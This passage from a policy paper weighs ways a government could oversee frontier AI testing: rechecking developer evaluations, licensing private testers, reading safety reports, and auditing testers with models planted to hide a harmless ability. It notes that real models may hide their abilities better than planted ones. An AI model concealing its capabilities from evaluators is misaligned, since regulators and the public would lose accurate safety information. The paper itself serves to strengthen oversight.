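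**Repeating tests** takes less work. If officials fully re-examined one model in four, the 120 person-years in the earlier calculation would fall to 30, plus the time needed to interpret the other models' results. Repeating only the original procedure would confirm the original score, including any mistake in it. Officials could instead use the developer's tasks but change the tools, give the model more time or remove its safeguards. They could also run the same tasks on older models, which was the most important comparison in the Fable case.

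Government staff would do better to focus their rechecks on models with surprising results, large jumps in ability or weak elicitation than to choose every model at random. At the rate in the invented example, two of 20 models a year would be bad, and a first reviewer who catches 80% of bad models would let through an average of 0.4 a year. Staff who recheck a random quarter of all models would find one of these mistakes about once in ten years. They should still keep a few random checks so that no developer can be sure of escaping one.

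Licensing the testers moves most of the daily work out of government. In the study by Stein and colleagues, public bodies that oversaw private auditors had fewer staff and could rely more on generalists. That is less likely to work for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide whether a verifier's methods are adequate and when they have become obsolete, and a generalist can't do either well. Whichever office makes these decisions will need the same specialists. The June draft of the bill gave the job to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), while the version introduced in July gives it to a new Under Secretary.

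The licensing office also needs access to everything the testers learn, including results left out of final reports. Stein and colleagues warn that private auditors may keep what they learn to themselves. Each year, an office that receives only summaries will know less about frontier models than the firms it supervises.

Reading reports takes few resources and can catch missing tests, broken promises and weak arguments. METR's May 2026 review showed how much a careful reader can find wrong with a developer's argument, but also that someone had to measure the model to learn whether it was safe. A government that only reads reports could use its findings to demand better ones, but it would have little basis for stopping a release or for reassuring the public that a good report describes a safe model.

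These arrangements can be combined. A government could write its own tests for weapons, license private firms to test for most other risks, and recheck doubtful results. It could then employ far fewer officials than the several hundred it would need to do everything itself, but some of them would have to be as skilled as the evaluators they supervise.

A government can check whether its licensed testers are good enough. Its staff could train some models to have a hidden ability, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, and mix them with ordinary models. Each tester would examine the whole set without knowing which models were which. The results would give the two pass rates that the invented example assumes. A tester who caught 16 of 20 planted models would have an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%, so the exercise would need repeating.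 It could also overstate the testers' skill if real models hide their abilities better than the planted ones do. To prepare the exercise, the government would need at least a small team that can train models and both hide and bring out their abilities.
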